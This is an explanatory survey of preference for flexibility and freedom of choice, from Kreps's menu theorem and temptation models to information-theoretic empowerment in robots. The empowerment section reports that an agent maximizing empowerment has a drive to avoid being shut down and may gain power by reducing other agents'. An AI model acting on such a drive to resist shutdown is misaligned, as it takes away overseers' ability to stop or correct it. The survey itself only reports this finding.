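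Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, obtains an additive formula without lotteries after relaxing both conditions 2 and 3. When negative weights are allowed, the sum over tastes therefore places no restriction on how a person ranks a finite collection of menus. The important part of Kreps's theorem is that all the weights are positive.

### Recovering the probabilities

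Lotteries identify the possible tastes but not how likely each one is, because multiplying probability by utility still gives the same numbers for both diners. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) recovers the probabilities using public news that bears on what a person will want.

Sadowski's example is a retailer who signs a supply contract today. Tomorrow the retailer will learn privately whether demand is high or low, and will want a large or a small delivery accordingly. The contract cannot depend on demand, because the supplier never sees it, but it can depend on a public index of consumer confidence. For each level of the index, the contract gives the retailer a set of deliveries to choose from. These may be lotteries, such as a 60% chance of a large delivery and a 40% chance of a small one.

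Suppose high and low confidence are equally likely, and the contract offers a choice between two lotteries. The retailer will pick the one with the better chance of a large delivery only if demand is high. Suppose also that the retailer would value raising that chance by 5 percentage points when confidence is high as much as raising it by 10 points when confidence is low. If demand is high, each extra point is worth the same to the retailer whether confidence is high or low, so high demand must be twice as likely when confidence is high as when it is low.

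A similar comparison for small deliveries might show that low demand is a third as likely when confidence is high as when it is low. Both findings hold only if high demand has a probability of 0.8 when confidence is high and 0.4 when it is low, which gives low demand probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6.

The rescaling that made the two diners indistinguishable doesn't work here. Rescaling the utilities for high demand would require multiplying 0.8 and 0.4 by one factor, and rescaling those for low demand would require multiplying 0.2 and 0.6 by another. But 0.8 and 0.2 must still add up to 1 after the change, and so must 0.4 and 0.6, which is possible only if both factors are 1.

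The method requires informative news. If confidence had no bearing on demand, the comparisons would provide no information about probabilities, and an index with two levels can never separate three tastes. The method also assumes that news changes how likely each taste is, but not how much is at stake under it. Sadowski shows that this assumption does not restrict choices between contracts, so those choices can never refute it. If missing a sale in fact costs the retailer more in a confident market, the calculation will count the higher stakes as a higher probability.

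Dekel and colleagues suggest another method, which uses something whose value does not depend on the uncertain taste, such as money. If a diner is unsure what they will want to eat but knows how much they care about money, the amount they would pay for each addition to a menu helps to reveal the probabilities of their different future tastes.

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine a person's ranking of menus with the person's later choices from those menus. When offered both dishes, the first diner should order steak about half the time and the second about 80% of the time. Ahn and Sarver characterise the case in which a person correctly anticipates their later choices, which neither the ranking nor the choices could establish alone.

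### When nobody can list what might happen

The diner can name the two tastes, but people often want flexibility without being able to say what they are guarding against. A traveller might carry spare cash in case something happens. Standard decision theory starts from a complete list of the ways the world might turn out, which this traveller does not have.

*Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (Kreps, 1992) reinterprets the 1979 theorem as a model of people who cannot foresee every contingency. The theorem needs only a set of alternatives and a ranking of menus, and it derives the list of possible tastes from that ranking. A traveller need not think of strikes, floods or broken card readers. They only have to act as if they had in mind the ways such events could change what their alternatives are worth.

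The formula represents the traveller as having a complete list of possible payoffs, so it is debatable whether anything is really unforeseen. Dekel and colleagues leave the question open. Kreps suggested that the formula may describe a person who foresees none of the tastes in it, and that choices between menus cannot show whether the person foresees them.

Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, argue that people who know their picture of the future is incomplete should behave differently as a result. They may not trust any single set of probabilities. In one of the paper's two models, they consider a range of probabilities and value each menu using the least favourable probabilities in that range.

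Suppose the first diner's probability of wanting fish could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Fish alone is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, steak alone 4.8, and a menu with both 9.3. The menu with both is worth 3.5 more than fish alone, compared with 2.5 more when the diner was sure the odds were even. Being unsure of the probabilities therefore makes flexibility more valuable for this diner.

It also makes a coin toss attractive. A dish that is fish or steak with equal chances is worth 6.5 under either taste, so its value does not depend on how likely each taste is. The diner prefers this dish to fish alone, which is worth 5.8, and prefers fish alone to steak alone. That violates independence, under which a mixture of fish with something worse must be worse than fish. Dekel and colleagues had asked for an example of a sensible response to unforeseen contingencies that their axioms rule out,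 and Epstein and colleagues offer this kind of hedging as one. The hedge protects the diner only if the coin is tossed after the missing details are settled. If it is tossed beforehand, the diner is left with either fish or steak and the same doubts.

At the extreme, the diner considers every probability from 0 to 1 and judges each menu by the taste it serves worst. Fish is then worth 4, steak 3 and both together 9. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, prove that this kind of pessimism can represent any utility function on menus that satisfies condition 2, even if condition 3 fails. The formula is

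V(A) = min over s of [max over x in A of U(x, s)].

For a finite set of alternatives, we can show why by defining a taste for each menu M under which everything in M is worth V(M) and everything else is worth as much as the best menu. A menu A then gets V(M) if M contains all of A, and the highest possible value otherwise. By condition 2, no menu that contains A is worth less than A, so the minimum value of A across these tastes is V(A).

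The diner ranks the three menus the same way under even odds as under complete pessimism, so the ranking is not evidence for either attitude. A ranking can distinguish the two formulas when it violates condition 3. Suppose a host expects one guest, who eats only fish, only steak or only pasta, and the host plans for the worst case. Adding steak to a menu of fish gains nothing, because the guest may eat only pasta, but adding steak to a menu of fish and pasta ensures that the guest can eat. No formula of Kreps's kind can represent this host's preferences, because under such a formula an option that adds no value to a menu still adds none after the menu is extended.

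## Whether options are good in themselves, and when fewer are better

A diner who is certain to order fish may still want steak on the menu. Barberà and colleagues list reasons for valuing such a choice apart from its outcome. John Stuart Mill defended freedom as a means to other goods, arguing that choosing develops a person's faculties and that people who are free to choose make a society more diverse. Robert Nozick defended it as valuable in itself, because he thought that people give their lives meaning by shaping them to a plan of their own. On either view, a measure of freedom has to reflect more than the value of the best available option.

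### Counting options

The simplest measure of freedom of choice is the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that it is the only measure that satisfies three plausible conditions. Here A ≽ B means that menu A offers at least as much freedom of choice as menu B.

1. Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom: {x} ∼ {y}.
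2. Two options offer more freedom than one: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus does not change their order. If x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

A transitive ranking meets these conditions exactly when it ranks menus by the number of options on them.

The proof starts with single options. Suppose a commuter can travel by bus, train, bicycle or car. By condition 1, {bus} ∼ {bicycle}, and adding the train to both gives {bus, train} ∼ {bicycle, train}. Also by condition 1, {train} ∼ {car}, and adding the bicycle to both gives {bicycle, train} ∼ {bicycle, car}. So {bus, train} ∼ {bicycle, car}, although the two menus have no option in common. Repeating these steps shows that all menus of the same size offer equal freedom. By condition 2, {bus, train} offers more freedom than {bus}, and adding the bicycle to both shows that a menu of three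 offers more than a menu of two. Longer menus therefore always offer more freedom.

Ranking sets of options by counting the options in each also satisfies Kreps's conditions. It matches the ranking of a person who has one possible taste for each option, gives every taste equal weight, and under each taste wants only the corresponding option. Few commuters are like this, since one who misses the bus may be nearly as happy with the train. Pattanaik and Xu thought the rule naive.

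Counting options also fails when there are infinitely many of them. A shopper with 50 dollars can divide the money in infinitely many ways, and so can a shopper with 100. For these cases, Pattanaik and Xu later proposed conditions that a ranking by volume satisfies.

Counting options also doesn't show why an option is missing. Barberà and colleagues compare a person who cannot play football because of a physical handicap with one whom the state bars from the team for being black. The two may have the same number of possible careers, but the person barred by the state has arguably lost more freedom.

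### Bad options and near-copies

Amartya Sen objected that condition 1 implies a person who may only hop home from work on one leg has as much freedom as one who may only walk. Sen found this absurd, because the person would choose to walk if they could. A similar objection applies to condition 2, since permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who may already walk.

Condition 3 is hard to accept when options are nearly identical. If {train} ∼ {red bus}, it implies that {train, blue bus} ∼ {red bus, blue bus}. But a commuter choosing between two buses that differ only in colour has hardly any choice, unlike one who can take a train or a bus.

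If the value of a set of options depends on preferences, someone must decide whose preferences count. Jones and Sugden suggested using those that reasonable people might have in the chooser's position. They call an option significant if at least one such person would prefer it to everything else on the menu. It seems natural that adding a significant option increases freedom and that adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged.

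However, these principles contradict condition 1. If every reasonable person would rather walk than hop, adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, but adding hopping to {walk} does not. This gives {walk} ∼ {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, but condition 1 requires {walk} ∼ {hop}.

Which principle to reject depends on why freedom matters. If it matters because it helps people get what they want, condition 1 is wrong. Sugden argued that if it matters because hard choices develop people's faculties, the principle to reject is that a significant option always adds freedom. A person choosing among three options that are difficult to compare may have to think hard, but adding a fourth that is obviously better removes that need.

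Foster gives up condition 1 and counts every alternative, on the menu or off it, for which, under every relevant taste, the menu has something at least as good. The menu {walk} scores 2, because walking is at least as good as itself and hopping, while {hop} scores 1. Adding hopping to {walk} leaves the score at 2. The alternatives Foster counts are the menu's cover in Kreps's proof, except that Foster starts from a given set of tastes instead of deriving one.

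Another reply is to measure how varied the options are. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, give each attribute a weight and add up the weights of all the attributes found in a set:

v(S) = Σ λ_A, summed over every attribute A that at least one member of S has.

An attribute counts once, however many members of a set have it. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, illustrate this with whales, rhinoceroses and sharks. Suppose the whale and the rhinoceros each have features of their own worth 3, being a mammal is worth 2, and the shark's own features are worth 5. Each species is then worth 5 alone. A whale and a shark together are worth 10, but a whale and a rhinoceros are worth only 8, because being a mammal counts only once. In the same way, a blue bus adds almost no value to a red one, because the two share nearly all their attributes.

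This formula is a special case of Kreps's, in which each attribute acts as a taste that any option with that attribute satisfies equally well. It handles near-copies well, but it handles bad options well only if the attributes they add are given the right weights. Hopping, for example, has features that walking lacks, and someone has to judge that those features are worth nothing.

Choosing the weights also takes a lot of work, because ten options have 1,023 possible attributes, one for each non-empty group of options that might share something. Comparing the options in pairs requires at most 90 judgements of how much one differs from another. But Nehring and Puppe show that these judgements determine the diversity of every set only if the attributes do not form a cycle. The attributes form a cycle, for example, when each pair among three options shares an attribute that the third lacks.

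### The value of freedom as such

Sen's objection assumes that an option's contribution to freedom depends on how good the option is. The philosopher Ian Carter rejects this assumption in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with Costella (2021). Carter accepts that the freedom to do something has a *specific value*, which depends on what that thing is worth, but thinks freedom also has a *non-specific value*, simply as freedom. People therefore have reason to care how much freedom they have overall, and a measure of it should not rate each option by its worth. If it did, talking about freedom would just be another way of talking about other goods. On this view, permission to hop home adds to a person's freedom, even if it is useless to them.

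Robert Sugden objects that any way of measuring the amount of available action reflects somebody's values. Carter replies that there may be ethical reasons to choose a measure, such as one based on the physical dimensions of action, that doesn't depend on how valuable the options are. Matthew Kramer proposes a compromise that starts from physical dimensions but gives more weight to more valuable freedoms. Carter thinks this still confuses how much freedom people have with what they can use it for.

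A more basic objection is that freedom has no value of its own to measure. *The importance of liberty is not in its value* argues that freedom matters only because it makes valuable actions possible. Carter's view, unlike this one, implies that something of value is lost when a person loses an option they would never take, even if the loss affects nothing else. The formal results cannot settle this disagreement, because they start from a ranking of menus and do not show which ranking is correct.

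Even if Carter is right, the longest menu is not always best, because the non-specific value of an extra option may be small compared with the harm it does. The usual argument that an extra option cannot do harm, as Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* summarises it, is that nobody has to take the option, so people who don't want it lose nothing and people who do gain.

Gerald Dworkin rejected this argument in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982). The argument assumes that an option nobody takes changes nothing else. Good's theorem similarly assumes that the act an agent would have chosen anyway is still worth as much as before.

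One of Dworkin's examples is prenatal testing. Before doctors could detect Down's syndrome in a fetus, parents had no choice about whether to have a child with the condition. Where tests and abortion are available, they now have that choice. Because an alternative existed, parents who would have continued the pregnancy in any case may have to explain their decision, and other people may hold them responsible for it.

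In Kreps's formula, by contrast, the utility U(x, s) depends on the option and the taste but not on the rest of the menu. A defender of the formula could describe the outcomes in more detail, so that having a child after declining a test differs from having one when no test exists. But then the new menu doesn't contain the old one, so Kreps's principle that a menu is at least as good as any part of it still holds but doesn't help answer Dworkin's question.

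Dworkin's examples show that particular choices can be unwelcome, not that people have too much freedom overall. Parents may wish a test did not exist but still want to live in a society that lets people decide such things for themselves.

### Temptation

An option can also do harm by tempting people. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider a person who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but will crave a hamburger at noon. The person values a menu A at

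U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

Here u(x) is how good the person thinks dish x is when nothing else tempts them, and v(x) is how tempting it is. At noon they order the dish with the highest u + v. Self-control makes them worse off by the difference in v between the most tempting dish on the menu and the one they order.

Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 4.

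| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian meal only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hamburger only | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 4 | 6 |

If both dishes are available, the person orders the vegetarian meal, but resisting the hamburger lowers their utility by 4. They would therefore do better at a vegetarian restaurant, even though they would eat the same meal. If the hamburger's v were 8, they would order it, and the menu with both dishes would be worth only 4.

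Kreps assumes that a menu is at least as good as any part of it. That assumption fails when fewer options are better, and Gul and Pesendorfer replace it with *Set Betweenness*. If A is at least as good as B, then A ∪ B is no better than A and no worse than B: A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

Set Betweenness allows for temptation but rules out a preference for flexibility, such as that of the diner with uncertain tastes, who valued the choice between fish and steak more than either dish alone. The formula of Dekel and colleagues can represent both diners' preferences because it allows tastes with negative weights. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula is the special case with a weight of 1 on the taste u + v and −1 on the taste v.

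*Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that Set Betweenness also excludes some kinds of temptation. Suppose the person is equally likely to crave a hamburger or cake, and resisting the craved dish lowers a menu's value by 4. Adding only the hamburger or only the cake to the vegetarian menu lowers its value from 10 to 8 on average. Adding both lowers it to 6, because the craved dish will always be on the menu. The menu with all three dishes is therefore worse than either of the two-dish menus that combine to form it.

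Robert Strotz (1955) explained the wish for commitment differently, as a conflict between a person's present and future preferences. On that account, removing the hamburger helps the morning self at the expense of the noon self, so it is not a clear improvement. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the person has the same preferences throughout, and removing the hamburger makes them better off.

### Binding oneself

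Some temptations are too strong to resist, however hard a person tries. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast, and to bind him tighter if he begs them to let him go. The last order is essential because, if he could get free by begging, he would still have the option of going to the Sirens.

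Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) uses the story of Ulysses as a model of how people who expect to act irrationally can protect themselves. The story violates the assumption that whoever later chooses from a menu will pick the option that the person who chose the menu would consider best. Good's theorem makes the same assumption, and Skyrms's compulsive loser violates it.

Binding oneself has a drawback, because circumstances may change. Suppose, in the original lunch example, that the vegetarian meal has a probability q of being spoiled and therefore worth 0, and that the person finds this out before ordering. At the vegetarian restaurant, their expected value is 10(1 − q). If both dishes are on the menu, they can order the hamburger when the vegetarian meal is spoiled, so their expected value is 6(1 − q) + 4q. Commitment is better when q is below one half. Above that, having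 the hamburger as a fallback outweighs the effort of resisting temptation.

The calculation also assumes that the person judges better in the morning than at noon. If the craving is a sign that they need more food than they expected, the vegetarian restaurant may be a mistake.

### Commitment in bargaining

Having fewer options can help even a person who has no problem with self-control, because other people respond to what that person can do. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives the example of a house worth $20,000 to a buyer and $16,000 to anyone else. Both sides gain from a sale at any price between these figures. Suppose the buyer and seller would normally settle on $18,000.

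Before negotiating, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which they forfeit 5,000 dollars if they pay more than 16,000 for the house. Paying 17,000 would then cost them 22,000, more than the house is worth to them. The buyer can truthfully say that they would rather walk away than pay that, and a seller who understands this does best to accept 16,000. The buyer saves 2,000 dollars by making higher prices too expensive to accept.

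In Kreps's model and Good's theorem, adding options does not change what the original ones lead to. This assumption fails in bargaining because other people's behaviour depends on the options a person has. A buyer's ability to pay more gives the seller a reason to ask for more.

The commitment works only if the seller knows about it and believes it. A buyer who keeps the bet secret gets no better offer and may have to turn down a price they would otherwise have accepted. If the seller has made a similar bet not to accept less than 20,000, the two may fail to trade.

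### The cost of long menus

Long menus also take time and effort to read. Kreps's formula counts the value of the best dish under each taste the diner might have, without subtracting the effort of finding it, and Good's theorem likewise leaves out the effort of choosing. In practice, the time and effort may outweigh what the extra options add.

Suppose each dish on a menu is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to a diner, and reading about each dish subtracts 0.1 from the value the diner ends up with. The best of n dishes is worth 10n/(n + 1) on average, so a diner who reads the whole menu expects to end up with 10n/(n + 1) − 0.1n. This is highest for a menu of nine dishes, at 8.1. For a menu of fifty it is only 4.8, because reading the menu subtracts 5.

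But the diner can stop reading at the first dish worth at least 8.6 and order it. The menu of fifty is then worth about 8.6 to them after subtracting the effort of reading, which is better than reading all of a menu of nine. A long menu is therefore worse only for someone who cannot stop looking, or who has to search through many poor options to find a good one.

The psychologist Barry Schwartz doubts that people can easily ignore extra options, such as 273 kinds of cereal they have never tried, and argues that abundant choice often makes people miserable. Experiments do not show this as a general rule. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 studies and found an average effect of almost zero, with more choice helping people in some studies and harming them in others.

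Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) found that whether large menus cause trouble depends on how difficult the task is, how complex the set of options is, whether people already know what they like, and whether they have to make a decision or are only browsing. In Kreps's model, a long menu is valuable because people don't yet know what they will like, so the same uncertainty can make options worth more and choosing among them harder.

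### Paying to keep doors open

Even when an option is worth having, people may give up too much to keep it. Shin and Ariely (2004) tested this in *Keeping Doors Open* with a computer game that had three doors. Clicking on a door took the player into a room, where each further click paid a small random amount. Players had a fixed number of clicks, so each move to another room used up a click that could have earned money.

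In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each. All three rooms paid 3 cents per click on average, though the payments varied more in some rooms than in others. For some players, the doors always stayed open. For the rest, every click shrank the doors to the other two rooms by one fifteenth of their original width. A door disappeared permanently after 15 clicks elsewhere, but one click on it before then restored it to full size.

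Players switched rooms 7.5 times on average when the doors stayed open and 16.7 times when they could disappear. The most profitable strategy was to pick any room and stay there. Players earned 8% less than this when the doors stayed open and 14% less when they could disappear. Some of this switching was reasonable, because players did not know the rooms paid equally and could only find out by visiting them.

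The second experiment tested whether not knowing the payments explained the difference. It gave 105 people 50 clicks each, with an average payment of 6 cents. Some practised first, and others saw descriptions of the payments and learned that the averages were equal. Both groups switched less than players who had neither, but people still switched more when doors could disappear.

That threat also led players to make more visits in which they entered a room, clicked once and left, 0.36 per game compared with 0.07 when the doors stayed open. Such a visit uses two clicks on travel to see one more payment, so it is an inefficient way to learn about a room. Players also took longer to give up on any room, and stopped visiting the first one they abandoned after about 27 clicks when doors could disappear, compared with 10 when they stayed open.

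In another experiment, some players paid 3 cents for each switch in addition to losing a click. The difference between permanent and disappearing doors remained.

To find out why, Shin and Ariely gave another 91 people rooms that paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average. Some players could bring back a door that had disappeared for 0, 6 or 30 cents. When this was free, players gave up no flexibility by letting a door go, but they still switched 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players whose doors stayed open and 12.8 for players who could not bring doors back. Raising the price of bringing a door back made no clear difference.

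Shin and Ariely conclude that people were mainly avoiding the unpleasantness of losing an option, not trying to stay flexible. A belief that options are good in themselves does not easily explain the result either, because players who could restore a door for free had the same options whether or not they let it disappear. But the groups averaged fewer than 20 people, so the experiment cannot rule out that a wish for flexibility explained part of the switching.

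The theorems do not justify these players' behaviour. Good's theorem concerns free information, and Kreps's condition compares menus but leaves out the cost of keeping them. In the first experiment, keeping a second door open would not have raised the expected earnings of a player who already knew that the rooms paid equally, and each click spent on it would have cost 3 cents.

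## Empowerment: measuring the futures an agent can bring about

The measures of choice described so far depend on either someone's tastes or a judgement about which options are really different. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), looked for a score that needs neither, so that an animal or robot could use it in any situation without a particular goal. They noticed that a bacterium surrounded by sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money in the bank can all do more. Players of the board game Othello also do better on average when they have more legal moves.

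Counting an agent's available actions is a poor measure of the futures it can bring about, because several actions may have the same result and a single action may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the agent's actions as a message that it sends through the world to its own sensors. The agent's *empowerment* is the most information about that message that it could recover from its later sensor readings.

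### Actions as messages

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a quantity with N equally likely values has log₂ N bits. In general, the *entropy* of an uncertain quantity Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over its possible values y. Entropy is zero when one value is certain and highest when all values are equally likely.

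Let A be the agent's action and S′ the state that follows. An observer who does not know the action has uncertainty H(S′) about the next state. Learning the action leaves an average uncertainty of H(S′ | A). The difference is the *mutual information* between action and state:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

The quantity is symmetric, so it is also how much an observer who sees the resulting state learns about the action.

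Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. If a robot always turns left, its turns carry no information, even if it could have turned right. *Channel capacity* removes this dependence. It is the highest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities would give. The empowerment of a state s is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to what follows:

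Emp(s) = max over p(a) of [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)].

The first term measures the variety of states the agent could reach, and the second measures how unpredictable the next state remains once the action is known.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes an agent with three options, one leading to a first state and two to a second. If the agent picks each option a third of the time, the mutual information between option and final state is 0.92 bits. If it picks the first option half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum, which is the same as for an agent with only two options. Exact copies of an option therefore don't raise the maximum, so a red bus and a blue bus to the same place count as one option if only the destination matters.

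Capacity describes what an agent could do rather than what it does. *The Geometry of Empowerment* calls this potential empowerment, and uses "effective empowerment" for the information that an agent's choices carry under a particular policy. The robot that climbs to the top of a hill is maximizing potential empowerment. A robot that has learned to go down the hill by many different routes has high effective empowerment.

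### A robot on a grid

Suppose a robot on a square grid can stay where it is or move one cell north, south, east or west. If a wall blocks its move, it stays in place. Each action has only one possible result from a given cell, so H(S′ | A) is zero. The entropy of the next state is highest when all reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in an introduction also called *Empowerment*.

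| Situation | Reachable states | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Open centre, one step | 5 | 2.32 |
| Corner, one step | 3 | 1.58 |
| Shut down, any number of steps | 1 | 0 |
| Open centre, two steps | 13 | 3.70 |
| Corner, two steps | 6 | 2.58 |

From the centre, the robot can take 25 different two-step sequences of actions but can reach only 13 cells, because some sequences end in the same cell, such as north then east and east then north.

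A robot that has shut down has zero empowerment because it ends up in the same state whatever it tries to do. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death and point out that an agent that maximizes empowerment has a drive to avoid it. A robot built to maximize empowerment would therefore have a reason to avoid being shut down, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

If one tile throws the robot into one of five cells at random, whatever action the robot takes, the variety term is 2.32 bits, as at the open centre. Knowing the action does not help predict the result, so the second term is also 2.32 bits and empowerment is 0. If another tile lets the robot move as intended half the time and throws it at random the other half, the intended cell has a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. Empowerment there is 2.32 − 1.77 = 0.55 bits, much less than in an ordinary corner.

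Klyubin and colleagues measure information that reaches the agent's sensors, not the state of the world. In one of their examples, a patient can make a particular neuron fire, and a neurosurgeon may see this happen, but it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the effect. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that an agent's empowerment over its observations cannot exceed its empowerment over states. The two are equal only if the agent's sensors can distinguish the states it would use to send the most information.

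Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the grid. If the robot could push the box and see where it went, empowerment was higher near the box. If the robot could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same everywhere. An immovable box lowered empowerment nearby by blocking the robot's way, whether or not the robot could see it.

### Fixed plans and plans that react

The original measure is *open-loop*, which means the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. A *closed-loop* version lets later actions depend on what the agent observes along the way.

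For example, suppose a robot waits one step while a lamp lights up green or red at random, and then presses a left or right button. The buttons work normally after green but are reversed after red. The lamp goes dark before the robot moves, and the robot's sensors then show only its position. If the robot chooses a button in advance, it is equally likely to end up on either side, so its open-loop empowerment is 0. Its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit, because it can look at the lamp first and choose the button that takes it to a given side.

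Gregor and colleagues show that the difference can be large in a less artificial case. Their agent crosses a square of cells laid out like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner where it is stuck for a long time. Because safe moves sometimes fail, an agent following a fixed plan soon loses track of which colour it is on. Open-loop empowerment in the square is therefore low, and it falls as the plan gets longer, so an agent guided by it would stay in a safe corridor outside. Agents that could react learned to reach different parts of the square.

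Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, but later work includes it more often. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from *directed information*, which counts the influence of actions on later observations but leaves out the influence of observations on later actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the same idea to measure people's influence, which some researchers propose that AI systems should increase.

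The distinction matters because an agent that reacts can seem to have influence when it is only copying. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of a robot that writes down the colour of each card a dealer draws. Every action it took can be read from its notebook, so the ordinary mutual information between the two is one bit per card, even though the deck determined everything it wrote. A score that counts only the randomness of each action given what the robot has just seen is zero for copying, but it is highest for a robot that fills its notebook with random symbols.

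### Estimating empowerment in large environments

A robot with five actions has almost 9.8 million action sequences over ten steps. If their results are uncertain, the standard method for finding the capacity is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It gives every sequence a starting probability, raises the probability of those whose results differ most from the average result, and repeats until the estimate settles. The algorithm soon becomes too slow as the number of steps grows.

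Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that considers fewer action sequences. It finds the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment, extends each from its end point, and repeats. For robots with continuous movements, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) approximates the effect of actions on the later state as linear and adds noise to the sensors. A method called water-filling then divides a limited amount of action strength among the directions in which the agent has most effect. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) describes a controller that uses such estimates to move at each step in the direction that increases empowerment.

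The noise is necessary because an agent that could set and read a continuous quantity exactly could send itself unlimited information. The amount of noise is somewhat arbitrary, but *C-STEP* (2026) shows that equal noise everywhere subtracts the same constant from every state's score, so it does not affect which state scores highest.

Gregor and colleagues instead train two parts of a system together. One part receives an option Ω at random and acts on it, and the other looks at the final state and guesses which option it was. The reward is

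log₂ q(Ω | s₀, s_f) − log₂ p(Ω | s₀),

where p is the probability of receiving that option in the starting state s₀, and q is the probability the guesser gives it after seeing the final state s_f. With 30 equally likely options, a confident correct guess earns log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits. The agent can earn this regularly only if different options lead to recognisably different places. An imperfect guesser lowers the average reward, so the average never overstates the mutual information. On a grid where random pushes followed a fifth of the moves, the 30 options learned to end in different small areas.

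Belikov describes a one-step version, in which a model predicts the action from the states before and after it. This is usually easier than predicting the next state, since few actions could explain a given change. But adding up one-step scores can miss influence that actions have only in combination. In Belikov's example, a signal turns on at the second step only if the agent's two actions differ. If the actions are random, neither one alone gives any information about the signal, so both one-step scores are zero. Together, the two actions determine the signal and carry 1 bit of information about it.

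### What agents do when they maximize it

In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) tested empowerment on a standard control problem, a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The controller could push the cart left or right with a fixed force. For each state, they simulated all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes and calculated how much information the sequences carried about the pole's final angle. If the pole leaned too far, no sequence could stop it from falling, and empowerment was zero. The controller always chose the push that led to the state with the highest expected empowerment. It kept the pole balanced, although nobody had given it that goal.

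A pole leaning to one side and swinging back towards upright scored up to 0.07 bits more than one in the upright position, but the controller could not reach such states and stay in them. Balancing therefore resulted from maximizing empowerment within the cart's limits, not simply from moving to the highest-scoring state.

Agents may also acquire tools or change their surroundings. *The Geometry of Empowerment* describes an agent in a grid where a key opens extra areas. The agent picked up the key, then went to the middle of the enlarged space. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put agents with different abilities in a world of blocks inspired by Minecraft, and the agents rebuilt their surroundings in different ways. If several agents share a world, one may be able to gain empowerment only by reducing another's.

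All these results depend on how many steps ahead the agent looks. Over one step, a robot in the middle of a locked, cross-shaped room of five cells has 2.32 bits of empowerment, and a robot in the corner of a large open hall has 1.58. Over two steps, the first still has 2.32 but the second has 2.58, so the ranking reverses.

Looking further ahead can make empowerment less useful. In a maze of 100 cells, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, corresponding to 11 and 46 reachable cells. Over 100 steps, however, an agent can reach every cell from every other, so all positions have the same empowerment. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere cannot use empowerment to choose between positions.

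### Counting paths instead of controllable outcomes

In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed a similar principle based on paths. A system feels a force towards states from which its possible paths over the next τ seconds are most varied:

F = T × (gradient of S(X, τ)),

where S(X, τ) is the entropy of the paths that start from state X, and T sets the strength of the force. In their simulations, a particle moved to the middle of a box and a cart swung a hanging pole upright. They suggested a deep connection between intelligence and entropy.

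The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis rejected this as a general account of intelligence in *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything* (2013). They pointed out that an ape offered a grape or a piece of cucumber takes the grape instead of keeping its options open forever. The physicist Hilbert Kappen objected the same year that, in discrete time, the proposal produces no force if the noise is the same in every state. The entropy of a random path is the sum of the uncertainties added at each step, so with equal noise it is the same from every starting point and has no gradient. Salge and colleagues also noted that attempts to derive the proposal's physical principle from thermodynamics had so far failed.

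The two measures differ most clearly on the tile that throws the robot at random, where one-step paths have an entropy of 2.32 bits but empowerment is zero. However, a generalised form of empowerment in which the agent acts only at the first step corresponds to a controlled version of causal entropic forces, according to *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025).

*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* also rewards variety, but it keeps an ordinary goal. The agent maximizes the expected value of

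Σ γᵗ [r(s_t) + α H(A | s_t)],

where r is the reward function and α sets how much the agent values randomness in its own actions. If two routes are equally good, the agent uses both. The randomness helps it to learn, while the reward remains the main reason for what it does.

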